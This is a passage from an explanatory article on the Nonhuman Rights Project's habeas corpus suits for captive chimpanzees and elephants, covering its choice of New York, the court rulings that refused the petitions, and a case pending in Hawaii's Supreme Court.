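If habeas corpus was unavailable, Wise planned to use *de homine replegiando* (roughly, "for recovering a man"), an even older procedure. It was a form of replevin, an action for recovering wrongly held goods, that applied to people. The procedure appears in English royal accounts from the 1160s. Villeins, the unfree peasants of medieval England, later used it to test whether they were free, as did enslaved people in America.

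The writ's great advantage was that it allowed a jury trial. Abolitionists in the Northern states valued it because local jurors were likely to side with a Black person against a slave-catcher. In 1786 Pennsylvania's chief justice recommended converting an enslaved person's habeas corpus case into a case under this writ so that a jury could decide it. Wise thought jurors might also be kinder to chimpanzees than judges. In a 2001 poll, 51% of Americans said that the law should treat chimpanzees much like children, with a guardian to look after their interests, and fewer than a quarter said that it should treat them as property.

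But the procedure was slow and cumbersome, and it had almost disappeared. Massachusetts abolished it in 1835, and Virginia had repealed it even earlier. Wise argued that it was obsolete only for humans, who now have better remedies. A judge already uneasy about a chimpanzee plaintiff might also have objected to a medieval writ. The Project didn't have to test this in its first cases, because it filed them all as habeas corpus petitions.

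### Why New York

The Legal Working Group compared all fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and twenty other common law countries. The list of legal questions grew to fifty or sixty, according to Bostonia. The questions included how readily judges revised the common law, what judges had said about liberty and equality, and who could petition for habeas corpus.

The Project also tried to predict how judges would behave. Posner, Wise's critic, had identified nine influences on judicial decisions, only one of which was legal doctrine. A "Supercrunchers" group looked for features of cases that might forecast their outcomes, as a university project had done for the US Supreme Court, and hoped to develop algorithms to make the forecasts. A sociology group studied the effects of ideology, psychology and similar factors. Wise later explained the choice of New York by its law and procedure,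 so it is unclear whether this research affected the choice.

At a meeting in New York City in October 2012, the lawyers picked the six most promising states. The Scientific Working Group then searched those states for animals to represent. On Easter Saturday 2013, the lawyers chose New York. Wise later told students at Harvard, "We really, really liked the way the courts talked about habeas corpus," and said the same of how they discussed autonomy.

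Wise described several advantages that New York offered:

- **A flexible writ.** New York judges had left the scope of habeas corpus vague, which gave the Project room to argue that it covered a new kind of captive.
- **Another try after losing.** In most lawsuits a final judgment prevents the same party from bringing the same claim again. New York does not apply that rule to common law habeas corpus.
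- **A choice of courts.** The Project did not have to sue in the county where an owner kept the animal, so it could look for a receptive judge and refile elsewhere if it lost.
- **A right to appeal.** Rule 7011 of the state's civil practice rules allows an appeal when a judge refuses to issue a writ of habeas corpus or an order to show cause.

The right to appeal was a major reason for the choice. Wise expected the first trial judges to refuse even to hold a hearing, and without an appeal the Project might never have reached a higher court. He also expected both his own side and the judges to make mistakes, so the chance to refile was valuable. Losing on appeal was still a danger, because trial judges would have to follow an unfavourable appellate ruling when the Project refiled.

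New York also had disadvantages. Its trial judges are elected, and Wise recognised that a judge might worry about how voters would react if she granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee. The state also had fewer common law rulings on equality than on liberty. The older equality rules mainly stopped innkeepers, carriers and sellers of food from turning customers away unreasonably. To strengthen its equality argument, the Project argued that judges should read constitutional ideas of equality into the common law.

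Choosing a state this way also invited the charge of forum-shopping, or picking a court for its likely verdict. Wise defended the choice by asking whether critics expected him to sue where he had no chance or to "throw a dart at a dartboard". State laws differ widely, and a lawyer with a new argument has good reason to start where the law is most favourable. The choice does limit what a victory would prove, since a New York ruling would not bind any other state.

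### Finding the first chimpanzees

Chimpanzees offered practical advantages as well as strong scientific evidence. They share more than 98% of their DNA with humans, and freeing them would threaten few livelihoods. Famous Trials' *Animal Rights on Trial* points out that a suit for cows or chickens would have drawn opposition from livestock owners, dairy farmers and food producers, and that one for dogs would have alarmed breeders and pet owners. An incomplete 2003 census counted about 3,100 captive great apes in the United States, nearly two-thirds of them chimpanzees.

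The Project planned to sue on behalf of individual, named animals and hoped that these cases would eventually help others. Lynch explains that a ruling for one chimpanzee might extend to other chimpanzees and then to all great apes. The Project could therefore ask a judge to decide about only one animal, but an opponent could still argue that the ruling might extend to many more.

The lawyers first chose Merlin and Reba, two chimpanzees at the Bailiwick Animal Park in Catskill, New York. Three weeks after Easter, Wise paid the admission fee and went to see them with a journalist and a documentary maker. He found only Merlin, who seemed to him depressed. Reba had died at about the time the Project chose her. In late September Prosin went back to check on Merlin and learned that he had died the previous day, after receiving too much anaesthetic for a root canal.

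The Project then decided to find every chimpanzee in New York State and sue for all of them in the first week of December. It found five:

| Chimpanzee | Where he lived in 2013 | His history, as Wise told it |
|---|---|---|
| Tommy | A cage in a shed at a used-trailer lot in Gloversville | Had worked in films and circuses |
| Kiko | A cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls | Partly deaf after a beating on a film set |
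| Charlie | The same storefront as Kiko | Had performed as "Charlie the Karate Chimp" |
| Hercules and Leo | The basement of a computer building at Stony Brook University | Young research animals on lease from a Louisiana laboratory |

Charlie died of heart disease before the Project could file. Hercules and Leo had spent six years as subjects of research on how humans came to walk upright. Wise wrote that scientists inserted fine wires into their muscles and regularly put them under general anaesthetic, and that Leo's heart once stopped during a procedure. Tommy's owner, Patrick Lavery, told Bostonia that Tommy preferred to be alone and enjoyed his television and stereo. Kiko's owners ran a nonprofit called the Primate Sanctuary.

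The Project spent years researching which state was best, then sued for whichever chimpanzees it could find alive there. Suica, Reba, Merlin and Charlie had all died before a judge could rule on their captivity. Their deaths strengthened the argument for a fast procedure such as habeas corpus over a slow one with a jury.

### What the Project filed in December 2013

The lawyers prepared three nearly identical petitions, one for Tommy, one for Kiko, and one for Hercules and Leo together. Each came with about a hundred pages of sworn statements from experts and an eighty-page legal memorandum. The experts lived on three continents, and the lawyers struggled to get their statements notarised in a form that New York courts would accept.

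The Project argued in its petitions that the chimpanzees' autonomy, which the expert statements were meant to prove, entitled them to bodily liberty. It did not accuse the owners of breaking any cruelty law. It also argued, on grounds of equality, that the state had no legitimate interest in letting anyone confine an autonomous being for life merely because it was a chimpanzee. It drew on *Romer v. Evans*, a 1996 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Colorado measure that denied gay people protection because of a single trait. The people in that case were already legal persons, so the comparison could help a chimpanzee only if a judge was willing to disregard that difference.

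The Project asked for orders to show cause, which would keep the chimpanzees out of the courtroom. It had spent years finding a state where it could choose its court, and had meant to file where it expected the most favourable hearings. But the New York lawyers it hired wrongly advised that it could sue only in the county where each chimpanzee lived, and Wise reluctantly followed their advice. The Project filed Tommy's petition in Fulton County on 2 December, Kiko's in Niagara County the next day, and Hercules and Leo's in Suffolk County that same week.

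## Why courts refused, and how the project answered

All three trial judges turned the Project down in December 2013, as Wise had expected. The judges in Fulton and Niagara counties heard its lawyers and decided that a chimpanzee is not a person who can use habeas corpus. The Suffolk County judge refused without a hearing. The Project appealed all three cases to the Appellate Division, the middle level of New York's courts, which has four regional departments. The Court of Appeals is the state's highest court.

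New York judges went on to refuse for several different reasons:

| Date | Animals | Court | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Tommy | Third Department | Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties |
| January 2015 | Kiko | Fourth Department | The Project wanted a transfer, not a release |
| July 2015 | Hercules and Leo | Manhattan trial court | The judge had to follow the ruling on Tommy |
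| June 2017 | Tommy and Kiko | First Department | These were repeat petitions |
| June 2022 | Happy, an elephant | Court of Appeals | Habeas corpus protects only humans |

### No duties, no rights

Peters wrote for all five judges who heard the appeal on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee, in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014). She conceded that the lack of precedent did not settle the question, because judges have often used habeas corpus in new ways. She refused to extend it to Tommy because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

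Her reasoning, which draws on two articles by Cupp, starts from a social contract. Society gives its members rights, and in exchange they agree, explicitly or implicitly, to accept responsibilities. Peters added that *Black's Law Dictionary* defines a person as having both rights and duties, and that corporations fit the definition because they have duties. The law cannot hold a chimpanzee accountable for its actions, so she thought it inappropriate to give one a right to liberty.

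A newborn baby cannot bear duties either. Peters acknowledged in a footnote that some humans are less able to bear duties, but wrote that human beings can do so "collectively". This changes the test so that an individual need not bear duties herself if she belongs to a species whose members generally can. Peters did not explain why other people's abilities should count in a baby's favour, and Wise had designed his argument from equality to make judges give that kind of explanation.

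In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise called Peters's ground for refusal "unprecedented". The Project's lawyers replied that she had confused an immunity-right, which requires no duties of its holder, with a claim-right. They also pointed out that judges had granted habeas corpus to people outside any social contract, including slaves and noncitizens, according to Jaffe (2015), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*. These examples are more persuasive than the distinction between kinds of right, because Peters was describing who can hold rights of any kind, and a judge who agreed with her would also deny a chimpanzee immunities.

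The lawyers then tried to meet Peters's test. In a later appeal for Kiko, the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that she had wrongly treated chimpanzees' inability to bear duties as a fact that needed no proof, and that "Kiko can shoulder duties and responsibilities". It filed new expert statements, including one from the primatologist Jane Goodall. The experts described chimpanzees that adopt orphans, ostracise others for breaking social norms, and inspect a road before guarding weaker companions as they cross it.

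This evidence did not persuade the judges of New York's Appellate Division, First Department, in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* (2017). They observed that nobody had suggested a chimpanzee charged with a crime would be fit to stand trial. Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe had told them that medieval and early modern courts tried animals for attacking people and eating crops, but the judges replied that none of his examples was modern or came from New York. They wrote that babies and people in comas have rights because they are "members of the human community".

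The new evidence suggested that chimpanzees follow rules within their own groups, which is different from owing duties under human law. By offering it, the Project also partly accepted a test that Wise considered irrelevant.

In February 2018, seventeen philosophers submitted a brief to the Court of Appeals in support of the Project, and thirteen of them, including Andrews and Comstock, later expanded it into a book, *Chimpanzee Rights*. They argue that the judges had shifted between three ideas of a person: a member of the human species, a party to the social contract and a member of the human community. They reject the first as arbitrary but think the other two, properly understood, could include Tommy and Kiko, as could the Project's own standard of mental capacities. The community standard does seem easy to use in Tommy's favor, since he had worked for humans in films and circuses and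 depended on them for everything.

The Court of Appeals declined to hear the chimpanzees' cases in May 2018. Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with that outcome because the petitions were repeats, but he wrote separately to reject the lower courts' reasoning. He argued that a being that cannot act morally can still be wronged, and that nobody objects when someone seeks habeas corpus for an infant or a parent with dementia. He thought the lower courts had relied on species alone, when they should have asked whether a chimpanzee's nature gives it a right to liberty. It may be arguable that a chimpanzee is not a person, he wrote, but "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing". He also doubted whether the court had been right to refuse the Project's first request in 2015. His opinion bound no other judge, but the Project could now quote a member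 of the state's highest court.

The duties objection returned in 2022, when the Court of Appeals rejected the petition for Happy in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, in an opinion by DiFiore. Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that the objection confuses those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. He argued that humans can give elephants rights even though elephants cannot give rights to humans. When Congress forbade people to capture bald eagles, for example, he said it gave eagles a right not to be captured. Wilson cited the 2004 whale and dolphin ruling in support, so he was using "right" more broadly here than Wise did.

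### Transfer is not release

In *Matter of the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Presti* (2015), the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, did not decide whether Kiko was a person. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that he was, and that the Project could sue for him. They still ruled against him, because a New York judge must dismiss a habeas corpus petition unless the captive has a right to immediate release. The Project wanted Kiko moved to a sanctuary, so the judges compared him to a prisoner who objects to the conditions of his confinement but not to the confinement itself.

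The Project had prepared for this objection and relied on cases about people who cannot live alone, several of which Jaffe collected. New York judges have used habeas corpus in child custody disputes since at least 1878, and a child who leaves one guardian this way goes to another. In 1981 a judge let a woman use habeas corpus to recover her incapacitated husband from his daughter.

Two rulings about prisoners were more closely contested. In 1961 the Court of Appeals let a man use habeas corpus to challenge his transfer from prison to an institution for insane prisoners. In 1986 it denied habeas corpus to a man who wanted only to leave a special housing unit within his prison. The First Department compared Tommy and Kiko to the second man. Fahey thought that court had misread the 1986 ruling, which distinguishes a move within one facility from a move to a different kind of institution. His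 reading seems better, since a cage in a storefront and a sanctuary in Florida are separate facilities.

In the second round of chimpanzee cases, the Project asked for "immediate release to an appropriate primate sanctuary" and insisted that it was challenging the detention itself, not the living conditions. The new wording did not change the outcome. In Happy's case, DiFiore treated the request for a sanctuary as an implicit admission that an elephant has no right to be at liberty. But a child who moves to a new guardian can't live as she likes either, and judges don't conclude that she has no liberty for habeas corpus to protect.

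### A second try in Manhattan

The Project chose New York partly because it expected to be able to appeal and refile if it lost. The Third Department accepted Tommy's appeal as a matter of right. But the Second Department dismissed the appeal for Hercules and Leo because it held that there is no automatic right to appeal an order made without notifying the other side. Whether the Project could appeal this kind of refusal therefore depended on where in the state it had filed.

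Since no appellate judge had ruled on Hercules and Leo's claim, the Project filed for them again in Manhattan. Justice Barbara Jaffe signed an order to show cause, explaining that earlier judges had heard from only one side. The order required lawyers for Stony Brook University to come to court on 27 May 2015 and defend the chimpanzees' detention. Jaffe did not issue a writ of habeas corpus or decide that the chimpanzees were persons.

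Jaffe agreed with the Project on most procedural questions. She found that New York does not restrict who may petition on a captive's behalf, that the Project could sue in Manhattan and that the Suffolk County refusal did not rule out another attempt. She did not have to follow the Fourth Department on transfers, because the First Department, which covers Manhattan, had taken a different view. The university warned of a flood of lawsuits over zoo animals, farm animals and pets, but she did not consider that possibility a good reason to refuse.

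She nevertheless dismissed the petition on 29 July 2015. A New York trial judge must follow another department's appellate ruling if neither the judge's own department nor the Court of Appeals has decided the point. She therefore had to apply Peters's ruling even if it was wrong, and the Project could not avoid that precedent by choosing its county.

Jaffe had doubts about Wise's theory too. She wrote that courts had not treated autonomy as a basis for granting rights, and that the past treatment of slaves and women as property was not an appropriate analogy for animal personhood. But she said of efforts to extend legal rights to chimpanzees, "some day they may even succeed".

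The Project filed again for Tommy in December 2015 and for Kiko the following month, also in Manhattan. Jaffe declined to sign either order, and the First Department agreed with her. New York law allows a judge to refuse a repeat petition if a court has already decided whether the detention is legal, the petition offers no new ground and justice does not require another hearing. The appellate judges complained that the Project had filed four identical petitions in four counties with nearly the same expert statements.

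The Project had some reason to object. Its second petition for Kiko stressed that the Fourth Department had refused him solely because of the transfer problem, so no appellate court had decided whether he was a person. The Project had also gathered the new expert statements to answer Peters on duties. In its notes on the ruling, it complained that the judges had ignored the hearing it had won for Hercules and Leo on a second petition. After 2017, though, it could no longer count on refiling for the same animal until a judge agreed with it.

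Hercules and Leo eventually reached a sanctuary without a court order. They went from Stony Brook to the New Iberia Research Center in Louisiana, and in March 2018 to Project Chimps in Georgia, as Andrews and colleagues report. Tommy and Kiko were still captive when the philosophers wrote their book.

### Happy and the fear of consequences

In 2018 the Project filed a petition on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about four decades. Other elephants there had fatally injured her first companion, and a later companion had also died. The zoo kept her apart from Patty, its only other elephant, because the two were hostile to each other. Wills (2022), in *Case Commentary*, reports that a Bronx trial judge heard the case over three days and accepted the Project's expert evidence. The judge still dismissed the petition, and the Court of Appeals agreed to review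 the case.

DiFiore did not dispute that elephants are intelligent and self-aware. She wrote that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", and that autonomy, intelligence and emotion do not determine who can use it. She thereby rejected Wise's premise that judges protect liberty because they value autonomy. If the right depends on being human, evidence about elephants' abilities cannot establish it.

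DiFiore also wrote that animals are not the equivalent of "things", because statutes already give them special protections. Fahey had made a similar point in the Project's favour, but DiFiore in effect put animals in a third category, protected beings without a right to liberty, which Wise's theory did not allow for.

Much of her opinion concerns her fear that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" by threatening farming, medical research, pet ownership and the use of service animals. She asked where judges would stop, and named dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens as animals that might come next. A Connecticut appeals court gave a similar warning in 2019 when it rejected the Project's petition on behalf of elephants in that state.

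Moving one elephant would not have abolished farming, and later judges could have limited the ruling. But it was fair to ask where to stop extending rights, and neither Wise's cut-off nor the Project's definition of autonomy was a good answer.

DiFiore told the Project to take its case to the legislature. She acknowledged that courts, not legislatures, ultimately decide how far common law habeas corpus extends, but she thought New York's many animal welfare statutes reflected a settled view that animals are not persons. She also thought a ruling for Happy would displace those statutes. The Project accepted that the zoo obeyed them all, so it could not avoid this objection by showing a violation.

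Judges Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. Wilson began with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo displayed in its monkey house in 1906. He argued that Benga and Happy had both suffered greatly from a confinement that broke no statute and did society little or no good, though he did not claim that Happy was human. He also argued that judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, and to remove wives and children from abusive men, when those captives had few or no legal rights. He wrote that refusing to do something because no court has done it before is "an argument against all progress". DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people and abused women and children "odious".

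Wilson wanted judges to weigh the value of a particular animal's freedom against the value of keeping it captive. DiFiore objected that judges would then be giving their opinion on where the animal would be better off instead of deciding whether its detention was legal. By her account, Rivera's dissent based the right to liberty on autonomy, which is closer to Wise's approach, but did not define autonomy.

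Wilson's test would also have required much more evidence about Happy herself, so that a judge could weigh the benefits of moving her. The Project's experts had described elephants in general and had not commented on Happy's circumstances, while the zoo's chief veterinarian said that moving her would cause substantial stress and endanger her health.

The Nonhuman Rights Project called the dissents "a tremendous victory" and planned to cite them elsewhere. But the ruling closed New York's courts to its habeas corpus petitions for animals unless the Court of Appeals reverses itself.

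### Other states

Courts outside New York have been no more receptive. In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a petition for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. One of them, Kimba, has since died. In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal for a group of chimpanzees at a zoo in the Upper Peninsula (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*).

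The Pennsylvania case, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, concerned five elephants owned by the Pittsburgh zoo and shows why Wise distrusted statutes. The trial judge consulted a general statutory definition and two dictionaries and concluded that the word "person" in the state's habeas corpus statute does not cover elephants. Kunselman (2026) adopted that analysis, but her own explanation was that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." Chattels are movable property, so she decided the question by the elephants' status as property. Wise had argued that a judge should issue the writ first and decide the captive's status afterwards.

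No American court has yet ordered the release of an animal on one of the Project's petitions. Courts in other countries have ordered animals moved to sanctuaries in cases brought by others. Wilson's dissent mentions an Argentine judge who granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia in 2016 and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil, and a Pakistani court that ordered an elephant's transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary in 2020.

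### Mari and Vaigai in Hawaii

The Project's most important pending case began in 2023, when it petitioned on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. A trial court dismissed the petition in 2024, and the state's Intermediate Court of Appeals ruled against the elephants on 28 January 2026. By late June the Hawaii Supreme Court had agreed to take the case (McKay, 2026, *Hawaii’s Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants’ Bid for Freedom*).

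Fahey, who had retired from the New York court at the end of 2021, filed a brief supporting the elephants on 9 October. Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, argues that a right to bodily liberty should depend on a being's nature, particularly its autonomy, and not on its species or its ability to bear duties. He discloses that he had voted to hear Happy's case but retired before the argument. His vote would not have changed the outcome, since five of the seven judges ruled against her. He asks the Hawaii judges, at a minimum, to consider Mari and Vaigai's claims on the merits.

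The judges heard the case on 9 November 2026 at a Honolulu school, in front of about 500 students. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that the Project's lawyer, Jake Davis, asked them to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they should go free. He was asking for less than an immediate transfer, but the judges would still have to accept that an elephant might be able to use habeas corpus.

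The Project also said much more about the animals' lives than it had in its first cases. It told the court that Mari and Vaigai share a 1.5-acre enclosure with nowhere to bathe and a dirt floor that is hard on their joints. These details could help with a judge who, like Wilson, wants to weigh how much a particular captivity harms the animal. They could also lead a judge to treat the case as a complaint about conditions, as the Fourth Department did with Kiko. As of early December 2026, the court had not ruled, and both elephants remained at the zoo.
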